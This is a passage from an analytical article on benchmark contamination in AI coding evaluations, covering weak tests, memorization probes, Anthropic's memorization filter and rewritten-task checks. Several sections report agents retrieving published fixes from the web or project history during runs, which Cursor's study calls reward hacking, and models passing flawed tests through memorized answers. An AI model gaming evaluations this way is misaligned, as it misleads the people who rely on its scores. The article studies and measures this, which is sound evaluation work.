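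The prediction about private projects is the useful one here, because an agent that is good at reading conventions should be good at it in any codebase. DeepSWE offers a partial comparison, since its tasks were written from scratch. Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% on it. When Anthropic read the failed runs, it found that on some ambiguous tasks the model had written valid or more rigorous solutions that the hidden tests rejected. In some cases the model had followed the codebase's conventions in its new code, which should help if the inference explanation is right.

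That account comes from one developer, Anthropic, describing its own model's failures without saying how many there were. It also fits poorly with Datacurve's estimate that DeepSWE rejects only 1.1% of correct solutions, though Datacurve made the benchmark. Still, the failures illustrate that a model good at reading code can't reliably tell which of several reasonable designs a test will accept.

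### Why weak tests explain little of the gap

Weak tests are common in SWE-bench Verified. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for an incorrect patch that would pass the tests for each of 49 tasks and found one for 28.5% of them. Rajan also found that, across 134 submissions to the benchmark, models passed tasks with weak tests about 14 percentage points more often than other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. Tasks with few tests may also be simpler in ways that a rough difficulty rating misses, which could explain some of the difference.

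Weak tests mostly cannot have pushed scores over the ceiling. The calculation above already gives Mythos Preview full credit for all 418 tasks that OpenAI did not fault, so undeserved passes on those tasks cannot explain the excess. False accepts can help explain it only if they occur on the 82 flawed tasks, where the tests reject valid work.

A test can have both faults if, for example, it requires a particular function name but barely checks what the function does. If weak tests are as common among the 82 tasks as in Rajan's sample, about 23 of the tasks would accept some incorrect patch. Even if Mythos Preview had submitted such a patch for every one of them, at least 29 of its 52 or more passes would remain unexplained. Rajan's search may have missed some weak tests, so 23 could be too low. But an incorrect patch would still need the required name to pass.

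Weak tests may explain more of the excess on SWE-bench Pro, where some tasks OpenAI counted mainly as overly strict may also accept incomplete work.

### Looking up the published fix

The original fixes for SWE-bench tasks are public, so an agent may be able to find them on the web or in a copy of the project that includes its later history. In June 2026, Cursor, which makes AI programming software, published a study of how often this happens, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI auditor read the records of 731 runs on SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without being shown which runs had passed. It classified 63% of the successful runs as ones in which the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

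Cursor then closed off the web and the project history and ran the benchmark again:

| Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

With open internet access, Opus 4.8 scored above every ceiling that the audits of SWE-bench Pro imply. With restricted access, it scored below nearly all of them. Memorization doesn't explain the difference, because a model's memory doesn't depend on internet access, though someone who saw only the first score might have suspected it.

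Opus 4.8 lost only 14 points without the search, although retrieved fixes had made up about 55 of its 87 points (63%). It could therefore still pass roughly three-quarters of those tasks, whether by skill or from memory. Restricting access can also remove legitimate help, such as online documentation, so copying may not account for all 14 points.

Older models seem to do this less. Claude Opus 4.6's score changed by less than a point, and Jain found generally smaller gaps for OpenAI's models than for the newest Claude models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by about 15 points with open access but by only six with restricted access, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two models depended on access to outside information.

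One of those tasks, based on a 2019 bug in the data-processing tool jq, shows how an agent might come to search for a fix. The environment contained a newer version of jq without the bug. When the agent couldn't reproduce the problem, it inferred that someone had already solved it and searched for the solution.

It is unclear how much this affects Anthropic's own scores. Anthropic reports 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, far below the 87.1% that Cursor measured with open access and fairly close to the restricted result. That suggests lookup inflated Anthropic's figures much less, but the comparison is rough because the two companies used different agent software. Cursor's environments also dated from before SWE-bench's maintainers made changes to remove later project history.

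### Agreement with arbitrary and wrong answers

A total score can't separate skill from exposure to the answers, because both raise it. A more revealing measure is how often a model matches details that skill doesn't help it find. A brilliant programmer is hardly more likely than an average one to guess an arbitrary name that a hidden test requires, and should be less likely to match a reference answer that is wrong. A high match rate on such tasks is evidence that the model has seen the answers, either in training or during the run.

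OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination this way. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, concerns web forms for editing database records. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote "`edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did add the parameter in version 4.1. The model then wrote that hidden tests would check the new behavior.

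This rules out a lucky guess for that task, but GPT-5.2 wasn't quite reciting a memorized patch either. OpenAI traces the knowledge to Django's release notes, and any programmer who uses a recent version of Django might know about the parameter too. The source doesn't matter for the ceiling, because GPT-5.2 still had knowledge of the hidden answer that the ideal agent lacks.

OpenAI doesn't show the reasoning for the other 30 tasks. It also doesn't report how many almost impossible tasks GPT-5.2 failed, or how many attempts it had. If the 31 tasks it passed were among the 82 flawed tasks, the model passed 38% of the flawed ones. Some of those passes could be good guesses.

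Land and Bikel provide a cleaner comparison, though from tests in which models choose the better of several responses. Their statistical method flagged some questions as having the wrong official answer. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, agreed with the official answer on 78% of these questions, while other reward models agreed on 38%. This unusually high agreement appeared only on tests of preference, not on multiple-choice tests of fact, so generally poor judgment doesn't explain it.

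The 38% shows why such a test needs a comparison group. With only a few options per question, a model that has never seen the answers will match some wrong labels by chance. It may also share the bias that produced a wrong label, such as a preference for longer responses. Because Land and Bikel find bad labels by looking for disagreement among strong models, a model with unusual preferences will tend to agree with more of those labels. The other reward models should have similar preferences, so they are a better baseline than language models in general.

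Land and Bikel call the result a screening signal, not proof of contamination. Skywork's developers trained the model on 40 million pairs of responses from public collections, which could overlap with the benchmarks. Or the developers may have tuned the model or its training data toward public benchmarks without including the test questions. They have not released the training data for this version, so outsiders cannot check.

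Agentic benchmarks contain wrong answers too. In one Flipt task, "is not one of" has to behave like "is one of", so an agent that passes has reproduced a bug. It might have copied the behavior from nearby code, made the same mistake independently, or seen the developers' original fix. One such pass is weak evidence that the agent saw the fix, but if a model passed most tasks of this kind while doing excellent work elsewhere, its results would be hard to explain unless it had seen the original fixes.

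### Weighing the evidence with a likelihood ratio

The strength of such evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the model has seen the answers. The likelihood ratio is

LR = P(result | exposed) / P(result | not exposed)

and it updates the odds of exposure:

odds after = odds before × LR

Suppose a task has a hidden requirement that follows from the project's conventions. A strong agent meets it 70% of the time if it has never seen the fix and 95% of the time if it has. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, so a pass is almost no evidence that the agent has seen the fix. If the requirement is instead an arbitrary name that an agent would choose 2% of the time without having seen the fix and 80% of the time after seeing it, the ratio is 40.

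With several tasks, the ratios multiply. Let p₀ be the chance that an unexposed agent passes each task and p₁ the chance that an exposed one does. If the agent passes k of n tasks and the results are independent,

LR = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In the invented benchmark, 20 tasks have tests that require a name the description never mentions. Suppose an agent passes six of them. The auditor now assumes that an unexposed agent has a 10% chance of guessing each name, and that an exposed agent remembers only some of the fixes and passes half of the tasks. The six passes contribute a factor of (0.5/0.1)⁶, or 15,625, and the 14 failures contribute (0.5/0.9)¹⁴, or about 0.00027. Their product is a likelihood ratio of about 4.2 in favor of exposure.

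If the auditor thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of exposure, that chance is now 51%. The six passes on supposedly impossible tasks don't raise it further because two of them would be expected from guessing alone, and an exposed agent would probably have passed more than six.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of successful guesses:

| Passes out of 20 | LR if p₀ = 10% | LR if p₀ = 20% | LR if p₀ = 30% |
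|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.2 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 340 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 27,000 | 87 | 5.7 |

Eight passes are overwhelming evidence of exposure if unexposed agents guess correctly 10% of the time, but no evidence if they do so 30% of the time. Most of the effort therefore goes into estimating this rate, p₀. One way is to test a model whose training ended before the developers published the fix, though such a model will usually be older and weaker. Another is to write new tasks with similarly arbitrary requirements and measure how often current models meet them.

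A ratio below 1 doesn't rule out memorization either. It is evidence that the agent didn't pass half of these tasks from memory, but an agent that remembered only two of the 20 fixes would get about the same ratio as one that remembered none.

The formula also assumes that the auditor chose the tasks without looking at the agent's results. Picking the surprising passes and leaving out the failures would bias the evidence against any model. The formula further assumes that the results are independent. If one developer named all 20 functions in the same style, an agent that has learned the style could guess most of the names, and multiplying the ratios would exaggerate the evidence.

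Nobody outside the two companies can do this calculation properly for Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI has not published its list of the 82 tasks, so readers know only that the model passed at least 52 of them. Many of the 82 may have requirements that a strong model could infer, and readers can't tell from the total whether the passes were on those tasks.

Anthropic checked its models' patches for signs of memorization, using a method covered in the next section, and concludes that memorization doesn't explain Mythos Preview's improvement over earlier models on these benchmarks. Both models' scores could still be too high, even if the improvement is entirely real, if Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, also memorized some of the fixes.

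### Why a score below the ceiling doesn't clear a model

When OpenAI published its audit in February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, below the implied ceiling of 83.6%. By the counting bound, a model could reach that score without passing any flawed tasks. Yet GPT-5.2 had already passed 31 almost impossible tasks, and all three models OpenAI tested for contamination, each from a different company, could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes.

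Memorization can go undetected when a score is below the ceiling, because agents also fail some sound tasks. Suppose that, without memorization, a model would solve 90% of the 418 sound tasks and none of the 82 flawed ones. It would score about 75%. If it also remembers the fixes for 30 of the flawed tasks, it scores about 81%, which is still below the ceiling.

A model can also remember fixes for sound tasks, but these never push its score over the ceiling, and sometimes they don't change it at all. In one case that Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference solution at the end. The patch it submitted contained the reference solution's exact helper functions, but the model might well have passed without them.

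Repairing a benchmark makes memorization harder to detect. If every task is sound, the ceiling is 100% and no score can exceed it, so a model that had memorized every fix would look the same as one that had solved every task. Claude Opus 5's 99.4% on the repaired SWE-bench Pro could reflect skill, memory or both. The flawed tasks that auditors remove are useless for measuring skill, but they are worth keeping in a separate set because a model that passes many of the impossible ones has probably had access to the answers.

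## Testing whether a model has memorized the tasks

A claim that a model has memorized a benchmark can mean that its training data included the tasks (exposure), that it can reproduce their fixes (recall), or that its score is higher as a result (gain). Evidence for one of these may show little about the others.

Anthropic searched the training data of Claude Mythos Preview and found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. Anthropic then altered 100 questions so that the answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two rival models all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals. If they had relied much on remembered answers, they should have scored lower, unless the new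 questions were easier.

A model can also recall test answers without scoring much higher as a result. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four base models, which have not been trained as assistants, keep writing after they answered a test question. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out other questions and answers from the same tests, including 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper marks all the recited questions wrong, which cuts the model's GSM8K score from 91% to 17%. But these figures imply that the model correctly answered about 86% of the questions it did not recite, compared with 92% of those it did. Recall seems to have added only a few points, unless the model had also memorized many questions that it never wrote out.

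Measuring the gain directly requires control over the training. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote new four-option tasks whose correct answer depends only on a private fact. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their scores on the same tasks. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from a chance level of 25%. If the models guessed whenever they didn't remember, the largest gain means they recalled about 14% of the facts, although the training had repeated each fact 64 times. Singh applied the extra training at reduced strength, so these numbers don't show how large the gain is in commercial models.

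In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), training a small model on six benchmarks raised its average score on them by 10.8 points, though its score on one of them, a mathematics contest, didn't change. A version trained on far more data, but not on the benchmarks, had an even higher average score, so a large increase in score doesn't by itself indicate memorization.

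The tests in this section bear on different claims:

| Test | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|
| Asking for details of a task or its fix | Exposure and recall |
| Asking which file to edit without showing the code | Familiarity with the project, perhaps recall of the task |
| Comparing patches with the reference solution | Recall during a run |
| Asking for answers without the usual tools | Recall, and a rough limit on the gain |
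| Altering the tasks | Gain, if the altered tasks are equally hard |

### Recall probes

For each task in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, reference solution and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Over 15 turns, GPT-5 could vary its prompts and write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

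All three models reproduced some details word for word, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence of memorization than others. Gemini received only the ID of a Django task and returned its description and fix, including the correct line numbers. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database "when username is None", and wrote the exact line that the developers had added, `if username is None or password is None`. The hint contained only the first half of that condition.

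Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from Astropy's code and the lines beneath it. The reference solution deletes those lines, so Claude had recalled code from before the fix. Every agent can read that code during a normal run, so remembering it would hardly help the model pass.

OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks produced strong recall, so the probe shows that contamination exists but not how common it is. A model that needs 15 turns of prompting may not recall the same details while it works on the task. A failed probe also doesn't prove that a model has no memory of a fix, since another prompt might have elicited it. Comparing benchmarks is more informative. OpenAI used the same method on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model produced a complete reference solution.

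*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports leakage rates for SWE-bench Verified. Human experts divided each issue into pieces and revealed them to the model from the vaguest to the most specific, checking after each round whether it had added details it had not been told. Every model tested showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recall of actual patch or test content on more than 18%. The 65% is hard to interpret because it includes naming the affected file or the logic of the fix, which a good programmer can often infer from part of an issue. The experts also didn't try the procedure on tasks too new for the models to have seen, which would have shown how often inference alone looks like recall.

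A more demanding test checks whether a model's output includes rules that appear only in the hidden tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes such an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker on Terminal-Bench and repeats it on version 4.0. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included possible hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on six. During ordinary attempts at 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro did so on nine and K3 on one.

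An automatic judge identified these candidates, and some may be good guesses. In one task the agent must harmonize a melody in the style of Bach, and Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the range of notes that the tests allow for each of the four voices. Textbooks give fairly standard ranges for choir voices, so general knowledge could account for part of the match. It is harder to explain Schaeffer and Räuker's other result this way. They edited a task file so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule. If the model had worked out the rule from the file, its behavior should have changed. The result also shows recall affecting an agent's work, which a question-and-answer probe can't show.

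### Naming the file without seeing the code

If a model has no access to a project's code, it should have trouble saying which file contains a bug. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the name of the project and the text of the issue:

| Source of the issues | Correct file named |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% |
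| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 50–68% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | Below 53% |

About a quarter of the issues mention a file path or an import that reveals the answer. The pattern remained when Liang and colleagues excluded these issues.

The gap between 76% and 53% does not measure memorization, because someone who knows Django well can guess that a bug in its `ModelBackend` login class is in `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. A model learns a project's layout from documentation and tutorials as well as from the code, so it will know the layout better when more people write about the project. Comparing against other popular projects reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since they may have more files or less predictable names. Liang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with RefactorBench, another of their comparison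 sets, whose task descriptions average 15 tokens compared with 451 in SWE-bench Verified.

The newer issues from the same projects are a better comparison. The best result on them is 68%, only eight points below the best on SWE-bench Verified. Memorization may not explain all of that difference, because human reviewers had removed vague issues from SWE-bench Verified, and the right file is easier to guess from a clear issue.

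The second test by Liang and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They deleted the functions that the reference solution changes and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. On SWE-bench Verified, up to 35% of the five-token sequences in a model's code matched the original, compared with 18% for newer issues from the same projects. Familiarity with a project doesn't explain this gap as easily. The models had seen the solutions, though possibly in later releases of the software rather than in the benchmark.

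In a third test, models were given the code just before a change and had to continue it. They reproduced at least one changed section exactly in 12% to 32% of tasks, and Claude 4 Opus had the highest rate. This test had no comparison set, and some one-line changes are easy to predict.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, conclude that models did three times better on SWE-bench Verified than on similar benchmarks. They asked two Claude models for all the files that a fix would change. BeetleBox supplied 500 issues from five other Python projects, and SWE-rebench, which regularly adds new issues, supplied 109 from January 2025 and 50 from September 2025. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

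| Information given, and measure of success | SWE-bench Verified | BeetleBox | SWE-rebench, January | SWE-rebench, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only, every file found | 65% | 12% | 17% | 12% |
| Issue only, at least one found | 73% | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| Issue and file list, every file found | 76% | 21% | 43% | 28% |
| Issue and file list, at least one found | 84% | 69% | 87% | 74% |

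The size of the gap depends on the measure. Given only the issue, the model did five times better on SWE-bench Verified than on BeetleBox at finding every file the fix changes, but only 1.7 times better at finding at least one. This is probably because fixes in SWE-bench Verified usually change a single file, so finding one is nearly the same as finding them all. Fixes in the other sets seem to change more files, which makes finding them all harder whether or not the model has seen the task.

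When the model also had a list of files, it identified at least one of the files changed by the fix more often on the January issues than on SWE-bench Verified. That measure favors fixes that change many files, because the model has more chances to be right, so the fairest comparison lies somewhere between the two measures. When the model had only the issue, it scored higher on SWE-bench Verified by both measures, which suggests some memory of the benchmark's projects or tasks. A cleaner study would match issues by project, number of changed files and clarity, so that only their dates differed.

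A model that can name the right file from memory won't necessarily score higher. In a normal run the agent can search the repository, so remembering the path may save time without changing the result.

### Anthropic's memorization filter

Anthropic's filter for Claude Mythos Preview uses a Claude-based auditor to compare each submitted patch with the reference solution and estimate the probability that the model memorized the fix. The auditor treats distinctive comments as evidence, along with verbatim code where other approaches were available. It has instructions to discount similarities that any competent solution would share. A simpler rule flags patches that repeat many of the reference solution's comments.

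If any attempt by any model looked suspicious, Anthropic removed that task for all of them. This kept the comparison on a common set and also removed tasks that only the earlier models may have memorized. Anthropic then recalculated the scores at every threshold for the auditor's probability. At its reference threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. Before filtering, the lead was 13 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24 on SWE-bench Pro. Since a substantial lead remained at every threshold, Anthropic concludes that memorization doesn't explain the improvement.

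However, as Anthropic relaxed the filter and suspicious tasks returned, the earlier models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The returning tasks were evidently hard for the earlier models. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder flagged tasks. The same pattern would also appear if Mythos Preview were good enough to solve them without memorization.

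The filter's effect on the ceiling depends on which tasks it removed. Suppose it removed 8% of SWE-bench Verified, or 40 tasks, all of them among the 82 that OpenAI judged flawed. To pass 94% of the other 460 tasks, Mythos Preview must still have passed at least 14 of the 42 remaining flawed ones. If the filter instead removed 75 flawed tasks, the model could have passed 94% of the rest without passing any flawed ones. If flawed tasks were no more common among the removed tasks than elsewhere, the score would still be about ten points above the ceiling. Outsiders can't tell which of these cases is closest to the truth without both companies' lists of tasks.

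### Can an imperfect filter produce the same curves?

The blog post *How good is Mythos?* reports an objection by K. Matthew Dupree, who wrote a simulation to test Anthropic's reasoning. Dupree found that if the detector makes mistakes, the method can make a model's gains look like skill even when they come entirely from memorization.

A small example shows how. Suppose an old model solves 400 of 500 tasks. A new model solves the same 400 and passes another 65 only because it has memorized their fixes. The filter catches 20 of those 65 and wrongly flags 30 of the others:

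| | All 500 tasks | The 450 left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| Old model | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Lead | 13 points | 10 points |

The lead shrinks by only three points, even though all of it comes from memory. Relaxing the filter also lowers the old model's score and leaves the new model's almost unchanged, which is the pattern Anthropic reported. Dupree is therefore right that the curves alone can't show whether a lead comes from memorization.

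Trying every threshold helps only if memorized fixes tend to get higher probabilities than other patches. A model that has memorized the idea of a fix but not its exact code could assign the fix a low probability, and then no reasonable threshold would flag it as memorized.

The objection depends on the filter missing many memorized fixes, 45 of 65 in the example. If the filter caught 52 of them and made the same 30 false flags, the lead would fall to about three points, and Anthropic saw no such drop. Anthropic doesn't report the filter's sensitivity, meaning the share of memorized fixes it catches. One could measure it by training a model on the fixes to some tasks and counting how many of its patches for those tasks the filter flags.

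Anthropic also has evidence that doesn't depend on the filter. It reports gains on internal benchmarks that are in no training data. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, held after Mythos Preview's training data ended, the model scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Although the olympiad tests mathematics rather than programming, these results together make it unlikely that memorization accounts for the whole lead on SWE-bench. They don't show how many of the 13 points on SWE-bench Verified come from memorization, so Anthropic's conclusion that memorization "does not explain" the improvement is stronger than its evidence.

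Reading values off Anthropic's chart, *How good is Mythos?* finds a median memorization probability of 42% for SWE-bench Pro tasks and 35% for SWE-bench Verified tasks, although OpenAI's probes had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro. The post infers that either SWE-bench Pro is more contaminated than people thought or the probabilities are unreliable. Another possibility is that SWE-bench Pro's longer prompts, which often specify names and interfaces, lead independent programmers to write more similar code. The auditor should discount such similarities but may not do so fully. The post also points out that the chart implies a score of 84.8% for Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Pro, while Anthropic's headline figure is 77.8%. This discrepancy makes the SWE-bench Pro curves harder to trust.

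Others measure similarity by counting matching text. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has models build whole programs from scratch and calculates what share of the 12-token sequences in their code also occur in the original project. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 of 186 tasks, while eight other models never did. Comparing models on the same tasks shows how much similarity the task itself produces. But a high match could also come from code that the agent found during the run, if it had access to any.

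Similarity can also vary for reasons other than memorization. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4's patches scored 0.35 and 0.61 on two similarity measures when it ran in Codex, but only 0.08 and 0.14 in a simpler agent program. The model's memory was the same both times, so a fixed cutoff for suspicious similarity could flag the model in one program but not the other.

### Closed-book tests

BrowseComp asks agents to find obscure facts on the web. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on it with search tools. Because some answers have leaked online, Anthropic also ran the model with no tools and no separate thinking step, and it answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. But in some of the longer responses, the model had worked toward the answer from general knowledge. Among responses of at most 5,000 tokens, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on memorization.

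This estimate is reasonable but not a strict bound. Some longer responses may also have relied on a remembered answer, and a model might recall more answers when it can think first. But some short correct answers could be guesses or quick deductions.

Memory probably adds less than 15 points to the score, because the agent would have found many of the remembered answers anyway. Suppose the model remembers 15.1% of the answers, regardless of whether searching would find them. An agent without memory would then score about 84.6%, so memory would add only 2.3 points. The gain could approach 15 points only if the agent could find almost none of the remembered answers by searching.

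Coding tasks have no exact equivalent, since an agent can't produce a working patch without the code. *How good is Mythos?* suggests asking a model to explain the fix from the task description alone, or to complete the description from its first sentence. The second is the better test of memory, because a skilled programmer can often guess a fix but not the rest of someone's bug report.

### Rewritten tasks

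If a model's score depends on memory of particular tasks, changing the tasks should lower the score. Rewording them is a weak test, because a score that doesn't drop when tasks are reworded may still rely on memory. In Singh's experiment, exposure still raised scores by 3.2 to 10.3 points after the tasks were reworded.

Chen and colleagues changed the code as well. Their software rewords the issue, renames the project's files, functions and classes, reorders the code within files and rewrites the part near the bug without changing what it does. In Django, for example, `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It translates the agent's work back into the original names, so the usual tests still apply. With all the changes together, scores on SWE-bench Verified fell for every model:

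| Model | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Renaming caused most of the decline, and rewording the issue had almost no effect. But renaming keeps the agent from using ordinary knowledge of Django as well as any memory of the task. In one Django task, the agent submitted the same patch with and without renaming, but needed 217 actions instead of 37 with the new names, mostly because it had to search for the relevant code. Unfamiliar names could also make code harder to understand even for someone who had never seen the project.

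To check this, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It solved 17.3% (19 tasks) with or without the changes, which suggests that the changes don't in themselves make tasks harder. The check is not very sensitive, though. On SWE-bench Verified the model lost about a quarter of its passes, and a similar loss here would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

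MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, for instance by requiring lowercase file names, and updates the tests and reference solutions to match. An agent that repeats the old solution should fail. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between the original and altered tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

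These drops may reflect memory of the original tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder or contain new flaws that would lower the ceiling. Either change would fit the similar drops for the two models. Running a model older than DeepSWE on both versions would help separate these explanations, because any drop in its score would have to come from the tasks.

### Comparing sound and flawed tasks

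On a benchmark with known flaws, one can also compare a model's results on sound and flawed tasks, since having memorized the fixes should help most on the flawed ones.

Several audits in 2026 split results this way, though not to test for memorization. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) found substantially higher pass rates on tasks labeled cleanly solvable than on tasks with possible problems, for all seven models it tested. Aggarwal and Hu found a similar gap on SWE-bench Verified. These gaps show how much flaws lower the agents' pass rates, but not how many of the passes on flawed tasks came from memory.

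A model would look more suspicious if it passed far more of Aggarwal and Hu's flagged tasks than the 31% that leading submissions averaged, and Mythos Preview's total implies that it did. To reach 93.9%, it must have passed at least 74% of the 117 flagged tasks, even if it passed all 383 unflagged ones. Judging by the regraded patches described earlier, the original tests seem to accept only about 45% to 61% of valid patches on the flagged tasks. Memorization could explain the difference, but so could better guesses about what the tests require, or sound tasks that were flagged by mistake.

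Results on SWE-bench Pro provide some evidence that models haven't memorized its tasks in a way that helps them. Dan and colleagues report that, with revised instructions, all the leading systems solve 15 of the 18 tasks that every agent had failed under the old ones. The original fixes were public before the models were released, so the models could have learned them, but they evidently didn't recall the details that the old instructions left out. In one task, the tests expected the name "Sample" for a Mac application, and agents kept returning "Sample.app" until the instructions specified removing the ending. These tasks may not be typical, since the auditors found some of them by looking at failures.

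Aggarwal and Hu propose a more direct test, which they have not yet run. They would prompt models for the details that only the hidden tests require, once with the issue alone and once with the repository, and compare the results by model release date. A model that can name an arbitrary detail only after reading the repository probably inferred it from what it read. Recall is the more likely explanation if a model can name the detail from the issue alone and models released before the fix cannot.
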